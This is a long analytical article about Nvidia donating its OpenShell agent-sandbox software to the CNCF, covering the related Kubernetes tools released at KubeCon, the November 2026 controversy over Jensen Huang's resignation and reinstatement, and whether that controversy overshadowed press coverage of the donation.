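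Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, makes a version of this argument in Barkley's post. He describes OpenShell as a shared foundation for developers and says the donation gives them "an opportunity to shape how agent security evolves". His organisation received the software, so the praise is to be expected. But "opportunity" is a fair word for a Sandbox project, because outside developers now have a way to influence the project and most have not yet used it.

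gVisor provides better evidence. Perot and Chen report that Google offered changes to the Linux kernel that would have made gVisor faster for everyone, and that the kernel's maintainers turned them down because Google wholly owned the project. gVisor's open licence didn't help. If this account is right, single ownership cost gVisor's other users a faster product.

Perot and Chen also point out that nearly all large technology companies use gVisor internally, but only Google, DigitalOcean and Modal sell general-purpose computing built on it. They think other large cloud providers probably stayed away because Google's control of gVisor was a risk. This is weaker evidence, because Perot and Chen are among the people who pushed for the donation, and they reached their explanation by ruling out low margins and a lack of demand. Amazon, for example, has its own software for isolating programs and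 may have preferred it. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted gVisor even though Google, a direct competitor of both, still owned it.

OpenShell, too, attracted large companies before it had a neutral owner. Red Hat lists itself, Nvidia, Docker, GitHub, SAP, Google and Dell as backers. Stevens reports that Derek Carr, a Red Hat engineer, said Nvidia had approached Red Hat about a problem both companies were seeing, and that "No one wants to work on this alone". The shared problem seems to have been reason enough for Red Hat to start. But some of the backers may also have expected the donation, and if they did, their support doesn't show what would have happened without it.

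Red Hat doesn't explain what "backed" means. Red Hat has put OpenShell into a product, and Google is working with Nvidia to connect OpenShell to Agent Substrate, but a backer could also be a company that has only agreed to be named. The list of backers includes Google, which designs its own AI chips, but not AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips. AMD engineers among the maintainers would be a much stronger sign of neutrality than another software partner.

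Public statements of support don't settle the matter either. In 2025 Cisco gave the Linux Foundation AGNTCY, its software for connecting AI agents from different companies. Cisco published statements of support from Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat, and Google's representative specifically welcomed the neutral governance. These statements show that large companies like to see such a move, but making one takes far less commitment than paying engineers to maintain the software for several years.

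### How much control Nvidia keeps

The main objection is that Nvidia can give away the name and still run the project. Suppose AMD proposes a change that would make it easier for agents in OpenShell to use its chips. If eight of ten maintainers work for Nvidia, the change depends on people whose employer would rather sell its own chips. They could delay reviewing it without ever rejecting it, perhaps for the legitimate reason that Nvidia's customers have more urgent problems.

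## The other software released at KubeCon

Nvidia presented three other tools with OpenShell. It published their code but did not donate them, so it keeps far more control over them than over OpenShell. Barkley's announcement also covered Agent Substrate, a project that Google donated to the CNCF and Nvidia contributes to.

| Software | Purpose | Started by | Controlled by | State in November 2026 |
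|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Restricts what agents can do | Nvidia | CNCF project | CNCF Sandbox, 0.1 series |
| Agent Substrate | Suspends idle agents and wakes them when needed | Google | CNCF project | CNCF Sandbox, version 1.0 |
| Nvidia Kubernetes Engine (NVKE) | Creates and manages Kubernetes clusters on graphics chips | Nvidia | Nvidia | Public preview |
| Nvidia Kubernetes Recipes (NVKR) | Builds the software those clusters need | Nvidia | Nvidia | Public preview |
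| Nvidia Snapshot | Starts a model server from a saved state | Nvidia | Nvidia | Newly published |

Nvidia has the same control over NVKE and NVKR that it had over OpenShell in October, because the code in *dsx-ai-factory/nvke* is in a GitHub account named after DSX, Nvidia's platform for AI data centres. The difference is easy to miss because all five are open source, and NVKE and NVKR have the same Apache 2.0 licence as OpenShell.

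### Agent Substrate

A coding agent typically works for a few seconds and then waits for the AI model to answer, for a test to finish or for a person to approve a change. Google's *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026) estimates that an agent can spend 90% to 95% of an interactive session waiting. A waiting agent uses no processor time, but its running programs and half-finished edits still take up memory.

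Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods. An operator can keep a pod running for every agent, which gives fast answers but ties up memory all day. If the operator shuts the pod down instead, the agent has to copy the code again, reinstall its components and rebuild its memory before it can continue. Google puts that delay at more than 20 seconds, which is long for a user waiting for an answer.

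Agent Substrate stores the agent separately from the pod that runs it, and keeps a small pool of pods switched on for all the agents to share. When a request arrives for a sleeping agent:

1. A router holds the request and alerts the controller.
2. The controller picks a free place in the pool.
3. Agent Substrate restores the agent's memory and files there, and the router delivers the request.
4. When the agent has finished its turn, Agent Substrate saves its memory and files again and frees the place for another agent.

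Google says the agent wakes up in under half a second. It resumes where it stopped, possibly on a different machine.

If agents are idle 95% of the time and each pod runs one agent at a time, a pod could in theory serve 20 agents, but only if they took turns perfectly. In reality, several will wake at once. Nvidia's *Agent Substrate* (2026) promises ten times the density of standard containers, which seems plausible on these numbers. The project's demonstration fits about 250 sessions on eight pods, or 31 per pod. If each pod still runs one agent at a time, the agents would have to be idle nearly 97% of the time. DZone (2026) rightly warns that the demonstration doesn't guarantee such capacity in production.

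Kubernetes can also be too slow for very busy agents. Developers who train or test agents may need thousands of separate environments at once, some of them to run a command that takes a hundredth of a second. Kubernetes needs seconds to create a pod, because it has to record the pod in a central database, choose a machine and set up the network. Agent Substrate skips these steps by reusing existing pods. Jago Macleod, who directs Kubernetes engineering at Google Cloud, said at KubeCon that the churn agents cause is "really not what we built Kubernetes for at all" (Faye, 2026, *Google retools Kubernetes for agentic workloads*).

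Nvidia says its contributions include a way to queue requests when every pod is busy, resource limits for agents that run in small virtual machines, and a design for pausing and restoring work on graphics chips from any maker. Nvidia is also connecting Agent Substrate to Dynamo, its software for running AI models across many chips. Dynamo can estimate when an answer will be ready, so Agent Substrate can suspend an agent during a long wait and wake it shortly before the answer arrives.

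Google first published Agent Substrate with the warning that it was "in VERY early development", according to The Stack's *With Agent Substrate, Google chases a Kubernetes moment for AI agents*. By 5 November it had reached version 1.0. Bradstock (2026), in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*, also announced that it was generally available on Google's Kubernetes service. So Google already offers customers a finished version of software that the CNCF classes as experimental. Both can be right, since a supplier can vouch for its own service before many others have tried the software, but buyers who plan to run it themselves should probably give more weight to the CNCF's label.

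*Agents that sleep on your own Kubernetes cluster with Agent Substrate* (Baeke, 2026) describes a first trial with a small agent on a local cluster. Baeke doesn't use Agent Substrate in production and considers it "a bit early for most of our customers", most of whom would rather have a managed service on Microsoft's cloud.

### The planned link with OpenShell

Nvidia and Google are working on an integration meant to let companies control their agents the same way on rented cloud computers and on their own machines. Barkley gives no date or design for it.

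Agent Substrate and OpenShell already overlap. Ibryam (2026) explains in *Where Kubernetes falls short for AI agents* that Agent Substrate runs each active agent in its own sandbox, using either gVisor or a small virtual machine. Its network gateway checks where a request is going and can add a key that the agent never sees. OpenShell does much the same with its proxy and placeholders.

OpenShell would probably add its finer rules for individual requests and its policy advisor. Agent Substrate needs an additional policy to inspect what an agent sends.

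Combining the two may take some work. OpenShell's limits on files and system calls normally depend on the real Linux kernel, which gVisor replaces with an imitation. OpenShell's restrictions would also have to be in place before an agent resumes on another machine. Passwords should be less of a problem. Saving an agent stores everything in its memory, including any real passwords, but both products can keep those outside the sandbox.

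### Nvidia Kubernetes Engine and Recipes

NVKE and NVKR are for companies that own and rent out large numbers of graphics chips. Their customers often want a ready-made Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that Kubernetes manages together. The companies then have to create the clusters, keep customers' systems separate, install upgrades and replace failed machines. They also have to find versions of the operating system, drivers, network software and Kubernetes that work together, and repeat this for each new generation of chips.

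NVKR uses Nvidia's recipes to build the operating system images and other packages that a cluster needs. Nvidia (2026) explains in an engineering post that each recipe defines a tested combination of software and chips. The recipe fixes every version, so an operator who builds the same image a month later should get the same result. The images are digitally signed so that the operator can check that nobody has altered them.

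NVKE uses these images to create the clusters. The operator first installs it on a small management cluster. When a customer orders a cluster, NVKE requests servers, installs the chosen release and joins the servers together. The customer chooses a Kubernetes version that the operator has approved and does not have to handle an operating system image. An operator can also use either tool without the other. *NVIDIA expands Kubernetes opportunities for MSPs* (Vizard, 2026) describes NVKR as best practices for deploying NVKE, which fits the name but understates what NVKR does, since it also builds software.

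Nvidia does not yet recommend either tool for production and warns that their behaviour may change between releases. It says that two operators of AI data centres, Firmus and SK Telecom, are integrating the tools, and that six software suppliers are adding parts of them to their products. Barkley says more cautiously that the eight companies "have aligned with NVIDIA on integration plans". None of this shows that a paying customer depends on NVKE yet.

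Several companies already sell Kubernetes distributions, such as Red Hat's OpenShift, which package it with an installer, tested components and technical support. *Nvidia opens NVKE and NVKR to manage Kubernetes on GPU infrastructure* (Kerner, 2026) reports Nvidia's statement that its tools won't replace mainstream distributions, but observes that they "touch the same turf". Both statements seem fair, since a bank that runs ordinary programs on ordinary servers has little use for NVKE, but a company that rents out graphics chips could use Nvidia's free tools for work it might otherwise have paid a distribution's supplier to do.

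A supplier might therefore doubt Nvidia's assurance, particularly if Nvidia's tools supported new chips months before anyone else's could. But Mirantis, Rafay and Spectro Cloud, which sell software for managing Kubernetes, have signed up as partners. They may see NVKE as a component that saves them work, or they may have decided it is safer to be on Nvidia's list of partners than off it. Red Hat is not on the list, although it works closely with Nvidia on OpenShell.

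### Nvidia Snapshot

A model server is a program that holds an AI model in the memory of graphics chips and uses it to answer questions. When demand rises, an operator starts another copy of the server. The new copy can take minutes to start its software, load the model's parameters into the chips and prepare its code to run fast on them. Nvidia noted in a post on an earlier version of Snapshot that the chips sit idle during this time, even though the operator has already reserved them.

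The size of current models explains much of the delay. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters. Even a compressed version needs about 464 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Nvidia figures in overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026).

Snapshot lets one copy of the server start up fully, then saves its memory, including the memory of the graphics chips, as a checkpoint. Later copies load the checkpoint and start with the model in place and the code already prepared. The data still has to move from storage to the chips, and Nvidia (2026) reports checkpoints of up to a terabyte. A checkpoint works only on machines with the same model of graphics chip and the same driver, so operators need to make new checkpoints after updating the driver.

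The technique predates this product. *CRIUgpu* (2025) described a way to save and restore programs on both Nvidia and AMD chips, and Nvidia released its own earlier version in May 2026. The *Snapshot* documentation for that version called it experimental and noted that one component needed privileged access to the host machine, which a careful security team would want to examine.

Three companies have reported start-up times:

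| Tester | What it started | Chips | Normal start | With Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | GLM-5.3 | Nvidia HGX B300 | About 8 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Saturn Cloud | Models on vLLM, a popular open-source model server | Nvidia HGX B300 | 2 to 8.5 minutes | 6 to 34 seconds |
| Nvidia | Models on three different model servers | Nvidia B200 | Minutes | 3.6 to 42.7 seconds |

With Snapshot, Crusoe's start became about 15 times faster. Saturn Cloud's starts became 15 to 20 times faster, if the models with the shortest and longest normal starts also had the shortest and longest starts with Snapshot. Nvidia's post begins with an AI-generated summary that gives a range of 8 to 36 times for the company's own tests.

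None of the testers is independent. Crusoe and Saturn Cloud worked with Nvidia on the product before its release as design partners, and Crusoe also contributes code to it. But they used their own workloads, and a gain this large is unlikely to be a measurement error. A more serious limitation is that Nvidia's times leave out obtaining a machine and loading the container image onto it. An operator who has to do both will wait longer than the times in the table. Nvidia also used fast shared storage from VAST, and slower storage would presumably lengthen the restore.

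Making a checkpoint took Nvidia between 15 seconds and 5.5 minutes. In every configuration it tested, making the checkpoint and restoring it once took less time than a single normal start, so even a checkpoint used only once saves time.

Suppose an operator pays $40 an hour for a machine with eight graphics chips and has to start GLM-5.3 on an extra machine ten times a day. At eight minutes per start, it pays about $53 a day for the 80 minutes before the machines can serve requests. At 31 seconds per start, it pays about $3.40 for roughly five minutes, saving about $50 a day.

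The operator could save much more on spare machines. If a new copy takes eight minutes to start, it may keep one running all day in case demand jumps, which costs $960. If its customers can tolerate a 31-second wait, it may be able to do without the spare, provided it can get another machine quickly when needed.

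## How Huang came to resign

In the two weeks before Huang resigned, news organisations reported that he had had relationships with an Nvidia executive and with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. They also reported that Nvidia had made large sales to a company that officials suspected of steering its chips to China. Huang has since admitted to having affairs. He denies sharing confidential information with the woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and he denies that Nvidia knowingly sold restricted chips to smugglers.

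### Why the reports concerned more than Huang's private life

The US government restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. A Chinese buyer may still get them if a company in another country buys them and ships them on, a practice officials call diversion. The buyer can also rent time on chips in a country such as Malaysia. The chips stay there, but the buyer gets the computing power that the controls are meant to withhold.

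Huang also dealt with both governments in person. ABC News' *Nvidia responds to report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026) describes him as a close ally of President Donald Trump and a guest at the White House dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, in September. ABC News also reports that in January Huang persuaded Trump to allow sales of advanced chips to China in a deal that gave the US government 25% of the profits. Someone close to Huang might therefore learn about American policy as well as Nvidia's plans.

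Nvidia's board was not ideally set up to investigate the company's founder. Until 12 November it had no chair, although it had had a lead director in recent years, and Huang sat on it himself while serving as president and chief executive. Shareholders had little reason to complain about this arrangement while the company grew.

### The report of 29 October

The New York Times first reported on 29 October that American agencies had been watching an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres, because they suspected her of helping China get around the export controls. According to the Times, they concluded that she was passing information to Beijing, and the surveillance showed that she had developed a close relationship with Huang. Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) quotes the article at length.

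The Times relied mainly on people who knew about the surveillance and spoke anonymously because the findings are classified. Readers can't check those findings, but intelligence officials took them seriously enough to brief Trump about a year earlier. He took no action. The Times attributes this to his reluctance to disrupt Nvidia's sales and trade with China, so we can't infer much from his inaction about the strength of the intelligence.

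According to Deutscher (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by a Chinese spy*, the officials believed that Huang was the target of an operation and did not know the woman was gathering information for China.

Nvidia replied that Huang's dealings with her were "not unusual or unexpected", because chief executives meet customers. It added that customers like Megaspeed receive no trade secrets. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the reports "baseless", and Megaspeed said it had hired outside lawyers to investigate. Because Nvidia had described the relationship purely as business, it looked either uninformed or evasive when the next reports appeared.

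Deutscher recounts that a Commerce Department official visited one of Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia about two years ago and found Nvidia chips in boxes instead of in server racks. This made officials suspect that Megaspeed meant to ship them elsewhere, although chips awaiting installation would also be in boxes. The department opened an inquiry, which the Justice Department took over in 2026.

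The Times' sources also said that Megaspeed had arranged to buy about $2 billion of chips in 2025 for data centres whose users appeared to be in China. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) cites the Times as reporting that a Megaspeed affiliate bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment. After its own inquiry, Nvidia called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". Huang also said that the dealings involved no irregularities, as Yang (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang calls Megaspeed ties normal amid Washington's spy probe*.

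### From 7 to 12 November

On Saturday 7 November, Moon (2026) reported in *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* that US officials said Huang had been romantically involved with the woman.

Nvidia published two statements the next day. In one, an email to staff titled *A Message to Our Company*, Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife, apologised, and promised to cooperate with an investigation. He named no one, so the email alone doesn't establish that the affair was with the Megaspeed executive. Yildirim treated it as an admission of that affair, which was the natural reading a day after those reports. PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026) later reported that Huang had acknowledged the relationship.

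In the other statement, Nvidia's board announced an investigation led by a committee of independent directors, with help from outside lawyers. The board added that it had "no reason to believe" that the affair had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, and that it had confidence in Huang. Both assurances were somewhat premature, since the investigation had not begun.

The independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz to run the investigation. Accounts differ on the dates of the board's statements, but Nvidia's notice of Tuesday 10 November refers to the investigation "as was announced on Sunday". The notice does not repeat the board's confidence in Huang, but this may not be significant, because the notice is a single sentence about hiring lawyers.

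By that Tuesday Nvidia also faced questions about its own conduct. Yildirim summarises a Bloomberg report that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, called Jeffrey Kessler, an undersecretary at the Commerce Department, in late summer 2025. Singapore had detained the Megaspeed executive, and Teter reportedly wanted to know whether the department's export-control office was involved. After the call, according to Bloomberg, staff in that office faced limits on their Megaspeed inquiry and had to send any request to Nvidia through Kessler. The Justice Department later asked them to pause the case.

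A company lawyer may reasonably ask why the authorities have detained a big customer. The serious allegation is that the call led officials to restrain their own investigators, which the order of events alone can't prove. The pause may also have an innocent explanation, because prosecutors often ask a regulator to stand back when they take over a case, and Deutscher had already reported that the Justice Department had taken over this one.

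On 10 November, Yildirim still wrote of one affair, but by 12 November the news agency AFP was reporting that Huang had resigned over revelations of two. The New Indian Express published the AFP article as *Who could replace Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (2026). *Who could replace Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (Cameron, 2026) describes the other woman as an employee, while Kelly's ITPro report on the OpenShell donation refers to a company executive.

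This relationship has no reported connection to China or chip exports. It matters to the company because a chief executive influences employees' pay and promotion. In 2018 Brian Krzanich resigned as chief executive of Intel, another chip maker, over a past consensual relationship with an employee that did not involve espionage.

The board stated its confidence in Huang on Sunday, but he had resigned by Thursday. Bloomberg's report and the news of a second affair both seem to have come out between those days, and either could have changed the directors' minds. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang’s Resignation* (2026) cites a Times report that President Trump urged Huang in a call to stay before the board accepted his resignation. The Times attributed this to two people with knowledge of the call.

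Sources also disagree about the day Huang left. Nvidia announced on 12 November that the resignation was effective immediately, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Names Colette Kress Interim CEO After Huang Resigns* (2026) gives 11 November. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) was online by 6:10 a.m. California time on the 12th, so the board had probably settled the matter the evening before, which would explain the earlier date.

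### The interim leadership

Huang gave up his seat on the board as well as his posts as president and chief executive. According to Nvidia, the other changes were:

- Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her existing job.
- Harvey Jones, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the first chair of Nvidia's board.
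- The board began a search for a permanent chief executive, inside and outside the company.

Kress knew the business well, but her career had been in finance, and Nvidia had no obvious successor to Huang. John Coffee, a specialist in corporate governance at Columbia Law School, told Cameron that Huang had "seemingly deliberately refused to create any number two". Some analysts favoured Ian Buck, the engineer behind CUDA, the software that lets customers use Nvidia's graphics chips for general computing.

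The search for a permanent CEO didn't get far. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Says It Is Selecting a Firm for Permanent CEO Search* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that directors had contacted Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm. The board said it was still choosing a search firm and had not formally engaged any candidates. Both accounts could be true if the contact with Haas was informal.

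On 17 November, the day set for Nvidia's quarterly results, the board also created a standing committee on national security and export controls. The committee had three directors, with Suzanne Nora Johnson as chair, and had to meet at least quarterly. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams would report directly to the committee as well as to Kress. This could be an improvement, because a compliance officer with doubts about a large sale could now take them straight to directors.

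### What investors thought Huang was worth

Nvidia's shares were falling before Huang resigned, as investors began to expect his resignation. The research firm Bernstein halved its price target for the shares to $200. "Jensen is Nvidia," its analyst Stacy Rasgon told CNBC. That judgement seems extreme, since the company had the same products, customers and engineers as a week earlier.

AI shares were already falling, so Huang did not cause all of the decline. On the day of the first Times report, Slashdot also carried a story that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was heading for a $500 billion drop in market value.

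Investors' reaction to Huang's return is better evidence, since a single piece of news explains most of it. The shares rose 33% when the market opened on 23 November, shortly after Nvidia announced his return, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang after Trump intervention* (2026) reports a gain of 31.5%. Either gain would roughly reverse a 25% fall.

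Some of that gain may have had little to do with Huang's abilities, because his return also ended an uncertain search for a successor and showed investors that the president supported Nvidia. Even so, the directors could hardly ignore a gain of that size, and they must have expected something like it when they voted.

### The return

Opinion in Washington was divided while Huang was away. Fortune was running Umoh's *Who inherits Jensen Huang’s empire?*, on the candidates to succeed him. A Fortune headline of 15 November quoted the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if Nvidia were a bank, "a lot of the executives would be removed". It also said that Huang was reportedly considering a return.

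Huang offered to come back the following week, and the board turned him down. The chair said the board "does not intend" to bring him back (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*), but it reinstated him only days later.

On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote on social media that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang. After the board did so on Monday, Trump cited an assurance from the attorney general that officials knew of no evidence that Huang had broken the law, and that his return posed no risk to national security. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump had let the news slip to a PBS journalist shortly before the announcement. PBS News quotes him saying the board had done "what we wanted them to do".

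Nvidia gave two reasons for the decision. After several discussions with Huang, the directors were satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. Input from senior levels of the US government had also made them confident that he was not a security risk.

The second ground is weak because the head of the government the board consulted had publicly requested the outcome and, according to ABC News, personally owns Nvidia shares. Asking the government was still sensible, since it can see classified intelligence that Nvidia's directors can't. The directors also voted before their own investigators had finished. If Kim's team later finds something serious, the board will have to explain why it didn't wait.

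The directors did have a case for acting quickly. They had no successor, the shares had fallen sharply, and the Justice Department had apparently found nothing against Huang. When Huang returned, he thanked employees, shareholders and industry leaders for their support. Jones stayed on as chair, which left the board with somewhat more power to supervise him.

### The hearings in December

Members of Congress from both parties criticised the reinstatement. Huang and Teter had already agreed to answer questions. The Select Committee on the CCP announced their agreement on 17 November in *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026), on behalf of the chairmen of three House committees, who wanted to examine "a potential breach of our national security".

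House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December and were not satisfied. The chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness" to national security risks, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*. This charge, that Huang ignored warning signs, is milder than collaboration, which would mean he knew he was helping China.

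Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) combines some principles for American AI policy with his fullest written answer to the allegations. The table gives his position in that statement and in his answers to senators, which Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

| Matter | Huang's position on 3 December | Still unresolved |
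|---|---|---|
| The Megaspeed executive | He gave her no sensitive or confidential information and did not believe she was a spy | Whether she worked for Chinese intelligence, and what she learned |
| The relationship with an Nvidia executive | He admits to "affairs", which he did not volunteer to the board | Whether it influenced any decision at the company |
| Export controls | Smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but Nvidia sold no restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them | Whether Megaspeed diverted chips, and whether Nvidia should have noticed |

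Huang also testified that the government had never given him a defensive briefing, a warning to someone foreign spies may be targeting. If that is true, officials told the president about the woman but didn't tell Huang, her alleged target. This helps Huang's case, since he can't easily be blamed for missing what the government knew and kept from him. It also undermines Nvidia's October statement that it was confident the government would tell it about any such threat.

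He was less convincing on Megaspeed. In October Nvidia had called the diversion claims debunked. In December Huang accepted that recent reports had raised "additional questions" and told senators that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had only just learned about from the press. Nvidia's earlier inquiry can't have been very thorough if it missed them.

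Part of the difficulty is that Nvidia sells many of its chips to computer makers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies that rent the machines to others. "They're not my customers," Huang said of the final users. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips, but he admitted that some customers and countries may not accept it.

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, asked whether Huang had misled the directors. Huang replied that the board had not asked him directly about the relationships until recently. This may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the board's satisfaction at his candour, because a chief executive who waits for the board to ask about a relationship with a subordinate is not being especially candid. Ricketts told Huang that he didn't believe a word of his testimony and called for subpoenas of the directors.

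Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice while Huang was out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. The White House was therefore more involved than Trump's public posts suggest.

### Where the investigations stand

A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. This doesn't clear Megaspeed, and the department could still find new evidence. Nvidia's directors have promised to complete their own investigation.

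The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. His testimony may be more useful than another session with Huang, because his department could explain whether Teter's call affected the Megaspeed inquiry. Radar Digital reports three proposals in Congress for tighter controls on technology exports to China. These could cost Nvidia more than the scandal, because they would apply no matter who ran the company.

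Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a committee of the board. Huang has decided that the chief security officer will report directly to him. Many companies do the same, but at Nvidia the suspected weakness was the chief executive's own contacts, so the directors would be wise to also hear from the security officer without Huang in the room.

Huang's return made the search for a permanent chief executive unnecessary, but his absence showed how badly Nvidia needs a succession plan. He could leave again, perhaps at short notice, if the investigations go against him. CBS News' *Nvidia faces even more heat after Jensen Huang's rocky Senate hearing* quotes a Wall Street analyst who expects the pressure to grow: "The knives are going to get sharpened."

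## Whether the controversy displaced the announcement

The headline on Kelly's report rests mainly on the judgement of Amanda Brock, head of OpenUK, who said that Huang's exit had overshadowed the OpenShell donation, which "should have been big news". Brock knows the field well, but OpenUK promotes open technology, so she will naturally rate such a gift more highly than most editors would. Kelly gives no count of articles and no comparison with other donations.

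The argument combines three claims:

- Few news outlets covered the donation.
- More would have covered it in a quieter week.
- The missing coverage harmed OpenShell.

OpenShell could have received little coverage for reasons unrelated to the scandal, since editors may ignore infrastructure software whatever Huang does. And even if the scandal did reduce coverage, OpenShell may not have lost any developers as a result.

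### The order of events

Barkley's post went online at 9 a.m. on Tuesday in Salt Lake City. News of Huang's resignation was out by early Thursday, about 46 hours later. A software announcement usually gets most of its coverage in the first day or two, so the resignation can't explain why a newspaper ignored OpenShell on Tuesday or Wednesday.

The earlier reports about Huang might explain why the announcement received little coverage. By Tuesday he had admitted to being unfaithful, the board had announced an investigation, and journalists were asking whether Nvidia had interfered with a government inquiry. A newspaper reporter covering Nvidia would have had little time for anything else since the weekend. Kelly blamed the "controversy" in a headline, and Brock blamed the "exit" in a remark. Kelly's explanation is therefore easier to defend.

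Nvidia could hardly have waited for a better week, because KubeCon's dates were fixed. A later announcement might have suited newspaper editors better, but it would have missed the conference, which brings together the engineers most likely to use OpenShell.

### Who covered OpenShell

At least six trade publications wrote about OpenShell or Nvidia's other KubeCon software in the nine days after the announcement. The coverage includes a second French report, LeMagIT's *IA agentique* (2026), on the arrival of Nvidia's and Google's projects at the CNCF.

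| Date | Publication | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | IT Brief (Sugue) | The donation of OpenShell |
| 11 November | SiliconANGLE (Stevens) | OpenShell as a defence against prompt injection |
| 12 November | LeMagIT | OpenShell and Agent Substrate joining the CNCF |
| 12 November | TechTarget (Kerner) | NVKE and NVKR, Nvidia's tools for Kubernetes clusters |
| 13 November | ITPro (Kelly) | The donation and the Huang controversy |
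| 19 November | Smarter MSP (Vizard) | NVKE and NVKR |

Sugue's article appeared a little over nine hours after Barkley's post. It covers the whole announcement but follows the post closely and takes its only quotation from there. Stevens's article is based on colleagues' video interview with two Red Hat engineers at the conference and mentions the donation in passing. It carries a disclosure notice, which in trade journalism usually means a commercial relationship of some kind. So two of the earliest reports gave OpenShell publicity but little independent scrutiny.

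Kerner and Vizard wrote about Nvidia's announcements but led with NVKE and NVKR. The scandal can't explain that choice, because it would have drawn attention away from all of Nvidia's software equally. Vizard's readers run computer systems for other companies, so a tool for managing clusters may have been more useful to them than OpenShell. Vizard mentioned OpenShell only late in the article, after two of the projects that Google donated.

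Kelly's own report also counts as coverage of the donation, and it may well have been written because of Huang. Three days after the announcement, the donation alone was no longer much of a story, but a scandal that had overshadowed it was a better one. That story introduced OpenShell to readers who might otherwise never have heard of it.

The New York Times, Bloomberg, Reuters and ABC News, which all reported on Huang, don't appear to have covered the donation. They probably wouldn't have covered it in any week, because general news organisations seldom report that an experimental tool for engineers has a new owner.

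The donation got modest coverage in the trade press and apparently none in the general press. This is well short of "big news", but whether it is unusually little depends on how much coverage similar projects get.

### A comparison with Google's donation

The closest comparison is with Google. On 5 November, five days before Nvidia's announcement, Bradstock reported that the CNCF had accepted three Google projects into its Sandbox: Agent Substrate, gVisor and OpenRL. Two of them deal with much the same problem as OpenShell, and Google's chief executive faced no scandal.

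Coverage of Google's and Nvidia's donations seems similar in kind and amount. InfoQ's *Google Donates Agent Substrate and gVisor to the CNCF* (2026) covered Google's gift for software developers, much as Sugue had covered Nvidia's for technology managers. LeMagIT put the two companies' projects in a single article, and Vizard described both. InfoQ's headline leaves out OpenRL, so a very large company's project can miss the headlines even without a scandal.

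This is weak evidence. Google's week was also turbulent, since the first report of a suspected spying operation had appeared on 29 October. Google gave away three projects at once, and one of them, gVisor, had been public for eight years. Some articles cover both donations, so the two sets of coverage aren't independent. The search for articles will also have missed some. The comparison makes it unlikely that Nvidia lost most of its trade coverage to the scandal, but it couldn't reveal a loss of two or three articles.

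SiliconANGLE published Devony Hof's *Red Hat introduces sandbox for OpenClaw agents* (2026), which covers OpenShell, the day before the first report about Huang. It published Stevens's article on OpenShell two weeks later, when the scandal was at its height. Both articles are short and based on conversations with Red Hat staff, so the scandal evidently didn't stop the site from covering OpenShell. But SiliconANGLE had a broadcasting studio at KubeCon and had probably arranged its interviews well in advance, so an outlet without such plans could have dropped the subject more easily.

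It is also hard to know how much attention the donation would have received without the resignation. KubeCon itself produces many announcements, and November had plenty of other AI news. *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026), an analyst's newsletter of 18 November, treats much of its news as a consequence of Huang's resignation, but it also covers a new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, Anthropic's stock market listing and Microsoft's plans for its Copilot assistant. If Huang had not resigned, these stories would probably have taken up much of the coverage his resignation received.

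The same was true two weeks after the donation. Robert Hof's *Jensen Huang returns, but controversies keep growing around Nvidia* (2026), SiliconANGLE's weekly column on business technology, began with several angry paragraphs about Huang's reinstatement. But it also reported that CrowdStrike was buying Zscaler, another security company, for about $44 billion. Even without the controversy over Huang, editors looking for security news that week had a far bigger story than OpenShell.

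### How one story displaces another

A television bulletin has a fixed length, so a long report on one subject leaves less time for the rest. A website can publish any number of articles, but only a few fit at the top of its home page.

Staff are often scarcer than space. If a newspaper's only Nvidia reporter spends Tuesday calling directors and lawyers, nobody may be free to write about OpenShell. Readers' time is also limited, and someone who reads one article about Nvidia a day will probably choose the one about a suspected spy over the one about file permissions.

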